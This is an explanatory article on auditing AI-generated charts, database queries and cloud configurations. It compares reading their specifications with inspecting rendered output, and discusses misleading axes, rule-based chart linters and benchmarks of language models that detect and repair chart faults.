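# Auditing AI-generated charts, queries and configurations through their specifications

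## What a specification is and what an auditor can inspect

A specification is a formal text from which a program produces a finished artifact, such as a chart, a table of query results or a running cloud service. The program is called the *renderer*, and the artifact it makes from the specification and the data is the *rendered output*. People wrote specifications by hand for decades, and AI systems now write many of them. When someone asks a chatbot for a chart, the model typically writes a few lines of plotting code, and a renderer turns them into a picture. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes a larger system of this kind, in which one AI agent writes a description of charts, data bindings and layout that several front ends can display.

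An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge whether such an artifact is right, can read the specification, look at the rendered output, or do both. Some check is needed because a generated chart can misrepresent its data. *Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) compares this to a generated sentence that gets its source wrong.

### From the request to the reader

Suppose a manager asks an AI system, in everyday words, to compare customer satisfaction at two branches. The data is a table with two rows, in which North scored 52 out of 100 and South scored 54. The model writes a specification in a language for describing charts, such as Vega-Lite. In *Vega-Lite*, Satyanarayan, Moritz and colleagues (2017) define the simplest specification as a data source, any transformations of the data (a filter, for example), a mark type such as bars or lines, and encodings, which tie columns of the data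 to visual properties such as height and colour. The specification can leave out many details, because the renderer uses built-in defaults for them. The renderer then produces the picture, and a reader looks at the two bars and concludes something about the two branches.

A fault can enter at any of these points, which *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) groups into curating the data, wrangling it into usable form, visualizing it and reading the result. An early mistake can stay harmless until a later choice hides it. For example, missing values that a dot plot would expose may not show in a histogram. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) lists several ways that charts written by AI systems can fail: the code can run without an error but use an unsuitable variable, the chart can show the wrong subset of the data or use the wrong scale, and a model can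 misread the picture.

A database query passes through similar stages. The request might be "which branch had more orders last quarter?", and the specification is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. PostgreSQL's *The Path of a Query* describes the next steps in that system: a parser checks the syntax, a rewriter applies stored rules, a planner picks the way to fetch the rows that is expected to run fastest, and an executor returns them. If the query names a *view*, a virtual table whose definition is stored in the database, the rewriter replaces it with the underlying tables. An auditor who reads only the query won't see that definition.

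For cloud services, the specification is a configuration file. HashiCorp's Terraform, for example, reads a file listing the networks and other resources someone wants and has the cloud provider create them. The rendered output is the running service, and the people who encounter it are its users and attackers. To inspect this output, an auditor has to probe the live system, because there is no picture to look at.

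### Declarative specifications and general code

Vega-Lite, SQL and Terraform's language are all *declarative*, which means the text states what the result should be and leaves the steps to the program that carries it out. HashiCorp's *Terraform Language Documentation* describes this as "describing an intended goal rather than the steps to reach that goal", and the order of the blocks in a Terraform file generally makes no difference. In SQL, the database's planner, rather than the person writing the query, chooses whether to scan a whole table or use an index.

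A plotting script in a general language such as Python can do much more than describe a chart. With Matplotlib, a common Python plotting library, a script can load a file, drop some rows, loop over the rest and compute a number before it draws anything, and any of those lines may affect the height of a bar. The range of an axis may depend on a calculation forty lines earlier, and often the only sure way to learn its value is to run the script. In Vega-Lite, the range has a fixed place in the text where a program can look it up, which makes automatic rule checkers (*linters*) practical. *RaivenTracks* (2026) argues for declarative chart languages because scientists can inspect the specification and intervene in it.

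A chart written in Python can still have a declarative specification. Altair, for example, is a Python library that compiles the author's code into a Vega-Lite specification, which a separate renderer draws in the browser (Balamuta, 2026, *Altair Cheatsheet*). An auditor can therefore read that specification, although it may not record what the script did to the data beforehand. Auditors will still encounter general code, because some charts are hard to specify declaratively. *Chart Specification* (2026), which covers 20 families of charts, adopts a hybrid format partly because network graphs, vector fields and treemaps are awkward to express this way.

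### A truncated axis in numbers

Here is a complete Vega-Lite specification for the two branches:

```json
{
  "data": {"values": [
    {"branch": "North", "score": 52},
    {"branch": "South", "score": 54}
  ]},
  "mark": {"type": "bar", "clip": true},
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "branch", "type": "nominal"},
    "y": {
      "field": "score",
      "type": "quantitative",
      "scale": {"domain": [50, 55]}
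    }
  }
}
```

The line `"scale": {"domain": [50, 55]}` makes the chart misleading. According to Vega-Lite's *Scale* reference page, this kind of axis includes zero by default, but setting a custom domain turns that default off. (The `clip` setting keeps the bars inside the frame, which a domain alone may not do.) The axis now starts at 50, so North's bar is 52 − 50 = 2 units tall and South's is 54 − 50 = 4. South therefore looks twice as good as North, although it is 3.8% better in the data.

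The statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure for this kind of distortion, the *lie factor*. datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* defines it as the size of the effect in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. The bars differ by (4 − 2)/2, or 100%, and the scores by (54 − 52)/52, or 3.85%, so the lie factor is 26. An accurate bar chart has a lie factor of 1. For two bars with a smaller value *a* and an axis that starts at *c*, the formula reduces to *a*/(*a* − *c*), here 52/2, regardless of the larger value. Starting the axis at 40 would lower the factor to 4.3, and starting it at 51 would double it to 52.

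The figure of 26 calls for some caution because the formula behind it is disputed. Lebedev (2001), in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, a post on Tufte's own website, objects that dividing one percentage change by another exaggerates the distortion. In Tufte's best-known example, fuel economy standards rise from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon while the line that represents them grows from 0.6 to 5.3. Tufte divides 783% by 53% to get 14.8. Lebedev would divide the growth ratios, 8.83 by 1.53, to get 5.78. His method gives the satisfaction chart a lie factor of 1.9. One reader replied, fairly, that Tufte invented the term and may define it as he likes. Both methods give 1 when the axis starts at zero, so the choice between them changes only the reported size of a distortion.

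A cut axis is also not always a *misleader*, a feature of a chart that leads readers to a wrong conclusion about the data. Bars show values by their length, which a cut axis shortens. A line shows change by its position and slope. Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* quotes Tufte's advice to use a baseline for time series "that shows the data, not the zero point". The same `domain` setting can therefore be a fault in a bar chart and good practice in a line chart.

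### Why neither layer contains the other

The truncated axis is an easy case because it is visible in both the specification, where a line sets it, and the rendered chart, where the label at the bottom of the axis reads 50. Many faults are visible in only one of the two, or in neither.

Different specifications can produce the same chart. One might compute an average from thousands of records while another plots an average that somebody typed in, and the bars would be identical. The same specification can also produce the same chart from different data. McNutt and colleagues show four datasets that produce the same bar chart, in which sales in Y exceed sales in X. The difference comes from a single outlier in one dataset and from a value that may have been entered twice by mistake in another, while a third has a very small sample. An auditor can see from the specification that the bars are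 aggregates of underlying data, but cannot see the outlier.

A second example from McNutt and colleagues uses real figures on energy use by country. Energy use plunges in 2012 when summed over countries but jumps when averaged. The reversal comes from the choice of `sum` or `mean` in the specification. But an auditor needs the data to discover that most of the 2012 records were missing and that the remaining ones came from OECD countries, mostly rich states with high energy use, because neither that word nor the line chart shows this.

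Conversely, one specification can produce different pictures, because the data at a web address may change and renderers have different defaults. Without the `domain` line, Vega-Lite draws the example's bars 52 and 54 units tall. Excel, given the same two numbers and no axis setting, will probably start the axis above zero. According to Peltier Tech, a website about Excel charts, Excel leaves zero off the axis when the smallest value is at least five sixths of the largest, even in bar and column charts. The site checked this up to Excel 2010, and Microsoft's *XL2000*, an archived support article, gives essentially the same threshold. The ratio for the two branches is 52/54, or 0.96, which is well above it. An auditor who searches the Excel file for a suspicious axis setting would find none, because the distortion comes from the renderer's default.

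The appearance of a chart can also depend on the software version. In August 2022 yhoonkim (2022), a contributor to Vega-Lite, proposed a setting that turns off the zero baseline by default for most marks other than ordinary bars and areas. A dot plot that uses the setting can look different in a release that predates it.

The result of a database query or a cloud configuration can also depend on defaults that the specification doesn't state. McNutt and colleagues describe a filter that keeps records marked "A" and silently drops the many marked "a"; restoring those records reverses the comparison between A and B. Whether the filter drops them depends on the database. MySQL's *Case Sensitivity in String Searches* explains that ordinary text comparisons in MySQL ignore case by default, so the filter would keep both spellings there. A cloud configuration file can create a storage bucket (a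 container for files) without mentioning public access. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that from April 2023 Amazon's cloud would block public access to every new bucket by default, however the customer created it, and would leave existing buckets alone. The same file, unedited since 2022, therefore creates a better-protected bucket now than it did then.

When a chart is on a web page, an auditor can also inspect a level between the two layers. The browser holds each bar as an element with a computed position and size, which a program can measure without interpreting an image. *VACP* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents access to interactive charts, separates these computed elements from the declarative grammar, which records the author's intended design.

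### How people check now

In practice, researchers mostly check the picture. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 usable accounts from a 2025 survey. The researchers surveyed, nearly all of them in the United States, each described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they judged the result. Of the 100 accounts of visualization work, 56 mentioned looking at the graph. One respondent called the result "literally visually validated". Across all kinds of task, 19.4% of accounts mentioned reading the code, 2.8% a test suite and 2.0% a check by another person. The counts include only what respondents chose to write down, so some reading of code surely went uncounted.

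Respondents were also more confident in their checking when the task was a chart, rating their confidence 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for other tasks. Across the whole sample, confidence was not reliably related to the checks people reported. One respondent described comparing the points on a graph with the data and confirming that the trend looked right. The satisfaction chart would pass that inspection because its bars end at 52 and 54 on the axis and South is ahead.

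An auditor has to weigh which faults each layer shows against the difficulty of obtaining the specification, the time and skill needed to read it, and the false alarms that any reviewer raises. *VisAudit* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that review and repair charts, examines this tradeoff experimentally by always giving the agent the rendered chart and varying what else it receives. One part of the benchmark includes correct charts, which the agent should leave unchanged.

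Scoring a reviewer on such a mixture takes more than one number. Suppose 20 charts out of 100 are faulty, and a reviewer flags 25 charts, 15 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 15/25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of faulty charts that the reviewer flagged, here 15/20, or 75%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. A reviewer that flags all 100 charts has perfect recall but 20% precision, so its F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a reviewer that never flags anything is right about 80 of the 100 charts.

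Precision also depends on how common faults are. The reviewer in the example wrongly flags 10 of the 80 sound charts, or one in eight. If it reviewed 1,000 charts of which only 20 were faulty, it would still catch about 15 of the faulty ones, but it would also wrongly flag about 120 sound ones, and its precision would fall to about 11%.

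## Rule checkers for chart specifications

Programmers have long run linters, or automatic rule checkers, on source code. *Linting is People!* (2025) compares them to a digital spell checker. McNutt and Kindlmann proposed linters for charts in 2018. In *VizLinter*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe the proposed linter as a tool that takes a chart or the code behind it, decides whether it passes, and explains any failure. McNutt and Kindlmann's prototype checked Matplotlib charts for problems that make them hard to read, and it covered only a few of the many rules they had collected.

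A linter takes almost no compute to run and gives the same result every time. An auditor needs to know which faults its rules can detect and how often they flag a chart that is fine.

### From a specification to a list of violations

*Formalizing Visualization Design Knowledge as Constraints*, by Moritz, Wang and colleagues, describes Draco, a 2018 system that represents charts as logical facts and design guidelines as rules about those facts. Draco is written in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out what is consistent with the stated facts and rules. VizLinter uses the same approach, with rules derived from Draco's.

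Suppose the AI system from the satisfaction example had the individual survey responses and wrote this:

```json
{
  "data": {"url": "responses.csv"},
  "mark": "bar",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "branch", "type": "nominal"},
    "y": {
      "field": "score",
      "type": "quantitative",
      "bin": {"maxbins": 10},
      "aggregate": "mean"
    }
  }
}
```

The linter parses this text and translates it into facts, giving each encoding a label:

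```
mark(bar).
encoding(e1). channel(e1,x). field(e1,branch). type(e1,nominal).
encoding(e2). channel(e2,y). field(e2,score).  type(e2,quantitative).
bin(e2,10).   aggregate(e2,mean).
```

One of VizLinter's rules is that no encoding may both bin a column (sort its values into ranges) and aggregate it (reduce its values to one number, such as a mean). In logical form:

```
hard(bin_and_aggregate,C) :- bin(E,_), aggregate(E,_), channel(E,C).
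```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Capital letters stand for any value that fits, and an underscore accepts any value. The solver looks for an encoding E that makes the whole right-hand side true. There is no `bin` fact for `e1`, so the rule does not apply to it. For `e2`, all three conditions hold with C equal to `y`, so the solver derives `hard(bin_and_aggregate,y)`. The linter turns that into a message about the y encoding and highlights the relevant place in the specification. *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* (2026) uses language models in place of the solver. The models receive a list of problems and a Vega-Lite specification and must name the problems present.

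Draco leaves out the left-hand side and writes such a rule as `:- bin(E,_), aggregate(E,_).`, which forbids any chart that meets the conditions. This suits a program that generates charts, because the solver discards charts that break a rule. An auditor also needs to know which rule a chart broke, so VizLinter puts a name on the left-hand side. Draco's successor, *Draco 2* (2023), also names violations.

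The translation into facts deserves as much suspicion as the rules. In the same notation, a rule against vertical bars without a zero baseline could read:

```
hard(bar_without_zero,E) :- mark(bar), channel(E,y),
                            type(E,quantitative), not zero(E).
```

Here `not zero(E)` holds whenever the solver cannot derive `zero(E)`. The truncated satisfaction chart from the previous section has no `zero` setting, only a domain of [50, 55]. If a translator followed Vega-Lite's default and added `zero(e2)` unless the author turned zero off, the misleading chart would pass. If it added the fact only where the author wrote `"zero": true`, the checker would flag every ordinary bar chart. To handle both cases correctly, the translator must treat a custom domain as overriding the default and check whether that domain includes 0. Excel has different defaults, so a translator for Excel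 charts would need different logic even if the rule stayed the same.

### Hard constraints and weighted preferences

Draco has two kinds of rule. A chart must satisfy every *hard constraint*, such as the one that a mark's shape cannot express a quantity. A *soft constraint* is a preference, such as putting dates on the x-axis, and breaking it adds to the chart's cost. If chart *v* breaks preference *i* a total of *nᵢ(v)* times, and that preference has weight *wᵢ*, then

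Cost(*v*) = *w₁n₁(v)* + *w₂n₂(v)* + … + *wₖnₖ(v)*.

Moritz and colleagues used this scheme to rebuild the preferences of APT, an older chart-design program. A quantitative column gets a penalty of 1 on the x- or y-axis, 2 as size and 3 as colour. A column of unordered categories gets a penalty of 1 on either axis and 2 as colour. If both columns of the satisfaction data are equally important, a chart with branches along the x-axis and scores up the y-axis has a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Showing the scores as shades of colour instead would raise the total to 1 + 3 = 4, so Draco recommends the first design.

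Experts can set the weights by hand, but Moritz and colleagues also learned them from two experiments on how well people read charts. Each training example is a pair of charts with a label for the better one. The algorithm counts how often each chart breaks each preference, then searches for weights that give the better chart the lower weighted total of violations. It penalizes any pair whose totals are in the wrong order or too close together.

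An auditor can treat a broken hard constraint as a finding, but a chart's cost only ranks it against alternatives. Because the cost is a sum, a chart with one serious distortion and nothing else unusual can have a lower cost than an accurate chart with several unconventional choices. The ranking also depends on the weights, and *Draco 2* warns that slight changes to them can lead to very different results. Its default rule set ranked 86 of 100 pairs of charts the same way as the original Draco's, and in the other 14 it preferred the chart that participants in an earlier perception study had also done better with. In a demonstration with Seattle weather data, only 18 of its 147 soft constraints affected the charts it recommended.

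### Marking the fault on the chart

A list of violations is little use to someone who has only the chart. *VisuaLint* (Hopkins, Correll and Satyanarayan, 2020) puts the warnings on the chart itself. It redraws the faulty element in a rough, hand-drawn style, sometimes with a short note. For example, it adds a sketchy arrow and a 0 at the foot of a truncated axis.

VisuaLint checks for five errors, and it needs both the parsed Vega-Lite specification and the SVG, the drawing that the browser displays. It uses the specification and its data to find negative values encoded as size, and the drawing to find missing legends and truncated axes. For charts with two y-axes, it reads the tick labels and compares how fast each axis rises. It also computes the perceptual difference between each pair of colours and flags pairs that differ by less than about 2.0, roughly the smallest difference people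 can see.

The researchers tested VisuaLint on 62 people recruited online. Each person judged 18 charts, three with each of the five errors and three without any. They then saw examples with the errors pointed out by a sketch-like mark, a line of text or both, and judged 18 new charts without any marks. Before the examples, they identified 11.15% of the errors. People who called themselves very comfortable with charts identified 10.0%, and those who called themselves very uncomfortable identified 9.25%. After the examples, people recognized 17.8% of truncated axes, up from 8.1%, and 57.5% of missing legends, the easiest error, up from 33.3%. Text explanations, with or without the marks, at least doubled overall accuracy, while the marks alone raised it by about half.

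All the participants saw some form of warning, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The second set of charts also carried no marks, so the study measured what people had learned from VisuaLint rather than how well they read a chart with the warning on it. The low detection rate at the start is the more useful result here, because researchers mostly check AI-made charts by looking at them, as the previous section described. These participants missed about nine in ten errors even though they knew to look for them.

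### Repairing the specification

VizLinter diagnoses faults and also proposes repairs. Its 41 rules cover unsuitable settings within one encoding, conflicts between encodings, encodings that don't fit the mark type, and typing errors. Chen and colleagues concentrated on faults that can stop a chart from rendering or presenting the data correctly, and left out most questions of readability.

Two visualization experts listed between one and five possible repairs for each rule, such as removing a bin, changing the mark type or requiring a zero baseline. VizLinter scores each repair by what it fixes and how much it changes:

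reward = (share of current violations removed) − 0.05 × (share of resulting violations that are new)

score = 0.8 × reward − 0.2 × (cost of the change)

The cost comes from GraphScape, an earlier model of how different two charts are. Suppose a chart breaks two rules. Ignoring the cost, a repair that fixes both scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and a repair that fixes one scores 0.40. A repair that fixes one and breaks a new rule scores 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.38, so at these default weights a new fault lowers the score by only 0.02. VizLinter then picks one repair for each broken rule to maximize the total score, treating identical repairs for different rules as a single choice. This is a binary integer programming problem, in which every variable is 0 or 1, and an off-the-shelf solver finished all the test cases within seconds.

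A repair can satisfy a rule but produce a chart that doesn't show what the user asked for. In the specification above, removing the bin leaves the mean score for each branch, which is what the manager asked for. Removing the mean instead would also satisfy the rule, but the bars would no longer show the branches' average scores.

Chen and colleagues tested VizLinter with 20 people who worked with visualizations, 12 from a technology and finance company and 8 researchers. Each person received 15 Vega-Lite charts containing one to three errors each, and had to find and fix the errors by hand before seeing VizLinter's suggestions. They fixed 77% of the errors and spent an average of 97.7 seconds per chart. Typing errors were the easiest to fix, at 90%, and conflicts between encodings were the hardest, at 70.8%. Only four people fixed a chart that broke the rule against using more than 20 colours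 for categories. Participants introduced a new violation in 23 of the 300 edited charts. They then accepted 90% of VizLinter's suggestions.

These results are good evidence for VizLinter as an editing aid but weaker evidence about auditing, because every error in the test broke one of VizLinter's own rules and all 15 charts contained errors. The study therefore can't show how many faults in real charts the rules would catch, or how many sound charts they would flag.

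Vega-Lite quietly ignores some invalid settings, such as a log scale where none can apply, and draws a normal-looking chart. The study's participants could find these errors only in the specification, and some overlooked them. The errors may be harmless in that chart, but a different renderer might not ignore them.

### What each rule needs to know

The table sorts common misleaders by the least information a checker needs to find them.

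| What the checker reads | Misleaders it can find |
|---|---|
| The specification alone | A bar chart with a written axis range that excludes zero; an inverted axis; a line that joins unordered categories; a 3D effect |
| The specification and the data | A log scale or a size encoding applied to negative values; values that fall outside the axis range; an axis far wider than the data; too many colours; years out of order |
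| The drawn chart | Points that hide one another; colours that look alike; overlapping labels; a truncated axis that the renderer chose; two axes that rise at different rates |

The same misleader can belong to different rows, depending on how the chart is specified. A truncated axis is visible in the text if the author sets the domain to [50, 55]. If the author writes `"zero": false` instead, the renderer picks the range from the data, and the axis may or may not start far from zero. When Excel truncates an axis by default, a checker has to look at the drawn chart or reproduce Excel's calculation. Measuring a distortion can also take more information than detecting it. The lie factor for two bars is *a*/(*a* − *c*), where *c* is the start of the axis and *a* is the smaller value. The specification gives *c*, but *a* is in the data, which is often in a separate file. VizLinter reads each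 column's range and number of distinct values from the dataset to check rules of the second kind.

Some faults can't be detected from the specification and data alone because they depend on how the chart is drawn. Moritz and colleagues give overplotting, where marks cover one another, as an example of something a high-level specification does not capture. Whether 5,000 points are readable or merge into a solid mass depends on the size of the chart and of the dots.

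A checker for Python charts can read either the script or the figure it produces. dartwork-mpl's *Lint (dm.lint)* checks the source text of a Matplotlib script against 15 rules, and AI assistants can call it while they write. GoldenViz analyses the figure object after the script has built it. Matplotlib has set the axis limits by then, including any that the script calculated from the data, so a checker can read them without tracing the code.

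Rule checkers also miss some faults entirely. One of VizLinter's participants complained that it could not determine whether a chart made sense for the data. *MisVisFix* (2025) similarly criticizes chart linters in general for finding structural faults rather than contextual ones. If a manager asked about satisfaction and the model plotted sales, the chart could pass every rule. An average that hides one extreme value can also pass, which is why McNutt and colleagues test charts by altering the data. Linters also need input they can read, and *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) points out that early linters assumed access to the data table or the chart's code.

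### How much harm the settings do

Rules about chart settings matter mainly if bad settings mislead readers. Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChartAttack* with 48 people in two equal groups. Both groups first answered questions about 25 correct charts. In a second round of 30 charts, one group again saw correct charts, while the other saw versions with misleading settings, such as an inverted axis, a log scale or a 3D effect. The data table behind each chart stayed correct, and a careful reader could still have worked out the right answer.

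In the second round, the group with correct charts answered 88.3% of the questions correctly and the group with misleading charts answered 71.9% correctly, a gap of 16.4 percentage points. Weaker chart-reading skill can't explain the gap, because the group with misleading charts had been slightly more accurate in the first round (88.3% against 85.2%). After adjusting for first-round accuracy, education, chart type and the kind of misleader, the researchers estimated that misleading charts cut the odds of a correct answer by about 73%.

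An auditor who compared only the data tables would have passed all 30 misleading charts. Most of the changes were to settings that a rule checker could read directly. But the size of the gap may not carry over to everyday charts, because the test questions came from a collection that the researchers had filtered to keep cases where a misleading design fooled AI models. The researchers found no significant effect for truncated axes, the best-known misleader, but the test included only two such charts, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The questions also had short factual answers, and someone who reads the labels on a truncated axis can report both scores correctly and still get the impression that South is far ahead.

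### When people dispute the rules

A linter enforces its author's view of good design, and designers disagree about what good design is. A few of VizLinter's participants rejected the rule that a bar chart's y-axis must start at zero. A line chart's y-axis often shouldn't, as the previous section explained. Hopkins and colleagues looked for a canonical list of chart errors and found none, and they note that best practice is still changing. McNutt, Stone and Heer (2025), in *Mixing Linters with GUIs*, add that existing linters do not model context and have mostly targeted people who don't need help, so the advice is often obvious or even annoying. When most of the charts in an audit are sound, false alarms can make the real faults hard to find.

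Narrower rules can solve part of this problem. The zero rule above contains the condition `mark(bar)`, so it never fires on a line chart. This works when the relevant context is in the specification, as the mark type is. It fails for a bar chart of temperatures in Celsius, where zero is an arbitrary point on the scale and the specification may not mention the unit.

Another option is to turn contested rules into weighted preferences. The University of Washington's *Draco a constraint based model for formalizing principles of good visualization design* (2018) presents this as a way to allow for personal preference and the conventions of a field. Weights help a designer choose between charts, but an auditor who has to pass or reject a single chart still needs a threshold, and people can dispute the threshold and the weights just as they disputed the rule.

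Linters can also let their users change the rules. McNutt, Stone and Heer explore this for colour palettes, and a business intelligence tool with more than 100,000 users at the Chinese technology company Ant Group uses an adapted version of VizLinter that includes the company's own guidelines. In an audit, the auditor should choose the rules, because otherwise whoever made the chart could switch off the rule it breaks.

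VizLinter mostly avoids the dispute by leaving out guidelines about perception, on the grounds that these have no clear right or wrong answer. This reduces false alarms, but a linter without these guidelines will miss the many misleaders that work through perception.

For an audit, it is probably best to report a measurement and let a person judge it. "The axis starts at 50, and the bars exaggerate the difference by a factor of 26" is useful even to someone who thinks bars may start anywhere, provided the report also includes the formula. VisuaLint comes close to this with its arrow and its 0, and its sketchy style is partly meant to signal that design rules are unsettled. This approach takes up the auditor's time, since someone has to read each measurement and decide whether it matters for that chart.

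## Language models and people reading the specification or the picture

A linter can apply only the rules written for it, whereas a language model can apply rules stated in plain words and try to find faults that no rule covers, such as a chart that answers the wrong question. A *model reviewer* is a language model asked to find faults in a specification or a rendered output. An auditor has to decide whether to give it the specification, the rendered output or both. The same choice arises with human reviewers, except that many of them can't read the specification.

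### Adding the picture to the text

The most direct experiment is in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* The researchers generated 2,000 Vega-Lite specifications by choosing chart settings at random, and filtered them so that each kind of fault appeared about equally often. A solver with rules from Draco then labelled which of 57 principles each chart broke. It found 12,858 violations, more than six per chart. The researchers also used an existing collection of 1,981 specifications from GitHub. Their converter could translate only 307 of these into Draco's format, and together those 307 broke 16 of the 57 principles.

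Each model received the list of principles, the specification and up to 50 rows of the chart's data. In a second run, four of the models also received an image of the chart, and the only other change to the prompt was a line announcing the image. The researchers calculated F1 for each principle and averaged the results, so a rare fault counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Generated charts: text | Generated charts: text and picture | Real charts: text | Real charts: text and picture |
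|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.678 | 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o | 0.529 | 0.564 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.324 | 0.319 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Llava 13B | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.184 |

These models are several generations old, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the scores. The picture raised Gemini's F1 on the generated charts by 0.038, which is about the standard deviation of its score between runs (0.041). The two smaller models gained almost nothing. Scores were higher on real charts, but those averages cover only 16 principles, and the models may have seen some of the GitHub charts in training, so the scores don't show that real charts are easier to audit.

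The experiment shows that a picture adds little for a reviewer who already has the text and is looking for faults that the text determines. The researchers picked the 57 principles from Draco's 206 because a specification is enough to identify them. The answer key therefore left out faults that come from the renderer, such as Excel's default axis or two labels that collide. A model could earn no credit for seeing those faults, so the experiment can't show how much a picture helps in finding them. It also can't show how much a reviewer loses when the specification is missing, because no run used the picture alone.

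### Which rules stay hard

Much the same team, Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026), tested five open models on text alone in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* and published a score for each rule. The best of the five, GPT-OSS 20B, had an F1 of 0.99 on log scales along either axis, but 0.04 on overlapping points and on overlapping bars.

A log scale appears as a word in the specification, so a model only has to find it. To detect overlap, the model has to work out how many rows of data land in the same place, and it may have been given only the first few rows. A person would see the overlap at once in the drawn chart. The picture might help most with rules like the one on overlap, but the published averages combine all the rules, so they don't show whether it does.

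The rules probably explain some of the low scores. One covers points that overlap, another covers points that don't, and a third applies simply to using a log scale. In Draco, rules like these are soft constraints rather than errors. A model with reasonable design judgment might not flag a harmless choice as a problem, and would score lower as a result.

The wording of the rules also affected the results. Two small models scored 0.058 and 0.073 when Sinnona and colleagues gave them the rules in Draco's logical notation, and 0.145 and 0.082 when the same rules were in plain English.

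An auditor who already has a formal rule should just run the solver. The reason to use a language model as a reviewer is to catch faults that nobody has formalized, and a test that takes its correct answers from a solver does not cover those faults.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

Models did much better at repairing charts than at finding faults. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the specified fault from 94.3% of 1,827 generated charts, and GPT-OSS 20B did so in 86.3%. The researchers call this an asymmetry between correcting and detecting, but repair was the easier task. Each repair prompt named one principle that the chart broke, whereas to find faults the model had to consider all 57 principles and decide which applied.

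The repairs were also less thorough than the 94.3% figure suggests. The total number of violations fell by only about 28%, so a chart that started with six would typically still have four or more. The solver checked only which principles the new chart broke, so a model could pass this check by deleting a column that the reader needed.

*VisAudit* makes a fairer comparison, using newer models and the same 1,900 flawed charts for both tasks. Agents received the chart, its plotting code, the source data and a written summary of what the chart should show. Gemini 3.8 Flash restored everything the flaw had changed in 68.0% of the charts when the instructions also described the flaw, and in 47.4% when it had to find the flaw itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.1% and 30.8%. Finding the flaw is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but repairing a known flaw can also be hard. None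 of the seven models fixed much more than half of the charts drawn as the wrong type, even when told that this was the flaw.

The benchmark also tested what happens when one of the inputs is missing and the agent has to find the flaw. These are the percentages of charts that two models fully restored:

| What the agent received | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, code, data table and summary | 39.7 | 27.7 |
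| Without the data table | 38.8 | 24.5 |
| Without the summary | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Without the code | 9.4 | 10.2 |

The large drop without the code mostly concerns repair, so it is weaker evidence for reading the specification than it looks. An agent without the code has to redraw the whole chart, and under 1% of the redrawn charts kept every detail that had been right. An auditor who only wants to know whether a chart is sound doesn't need to redraw it.

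The drop without the summary is more relevant to auditing. Several of the flaws, such as a colour or chart type that contradicts the author's intention, are flaws only because of that intention, which neither the code nor the picture records. The summaries in this test stated it correctly and at length, in a median of 285 words, but someone auditing a chatbot's chart may have only the user's one-line request. The data table may have mattered so little because the long summaries already contained many of the figures.

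*VisAudit* added 300 correct charts and told the agents that a chart might need no repair, but the agents often changed the correct charts anyway. The seven models left between 32.7% and 72.0% of them unchanged. Qwen left the most unchanged, but it was also among the worst at restoring flawed charts, which suggests that its high rate came partly from failing to detect problems. Gemini restored the most flawed charts and left 64.0% of the correct ones unchanged.

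### Reading only the code

*ChartRevise* (Tang, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can judge chart edits from code, without seeing the charts. A user asks for a change, and a model rewrites the plotting program. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, compares the old and new programs. It checks whether the new program makes every requested change, updates whatever depends on those changes (removing a series should also remove its legend entry) and leaves everything else alone.

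The researchers compared these verdicts with people's judgements on outputs from 200 paired tasks. The model and the people agreed on 93% of the outputs. Some disagreements came from layout effects, such as overlapping elements, which appear only once the program has drawn the chart. Reading the code rather than the picture also let the model assess programs that crashed and drew nothing.

The 93% agreement covers only whether the code met each requirement on a list, which the model checked much as a linter does. The model didn't have to judge whether the chart would mislead anybody, so the truncated satisfaction chart from earlier would have counted as a perfect edit if a user had asked for an axis from 50 to 55. Agreement can also be high because one verdict is much more common than the other.

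The verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. While building their dataset, Tang and colleagues first had a model give one overall judgement on each edit from both the code and the pictures. Of the judged edits that combined several requests, it approved 34.6% even though at least one requested change was missing. They found these cases by splitting each instruction into separate requirements and having a different model check them one at a time. An auditor can easily do the same, whether the reviewer reads the specification or the picture.

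### Reading only the picture

Some results for pictures look excellent. *MisVisFix* used two 2025 models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, to look for 74 kinds of problem in chart images. On 360 misleading and 90 valid charts, it reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for the same models with a plainer prompt. The gain came from giving the models the full catalogue of problems and taking them through the chart in steps, from its type and axes to its colours and data.

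The linter VizLinter scored 0.61 in the same evaluation, but this does not show that checking pictures works better than checking specifications. VizLinter needs Vega-Lite text, so the researchers rebuilt specifications by hand from the images, which they could do for only about 35% of the charts. They then scored it on problems that its 41 rules were never meant to cover. The test set also inflates the precision of *MisVisFix* somewhat, because four in five charts were misleading.

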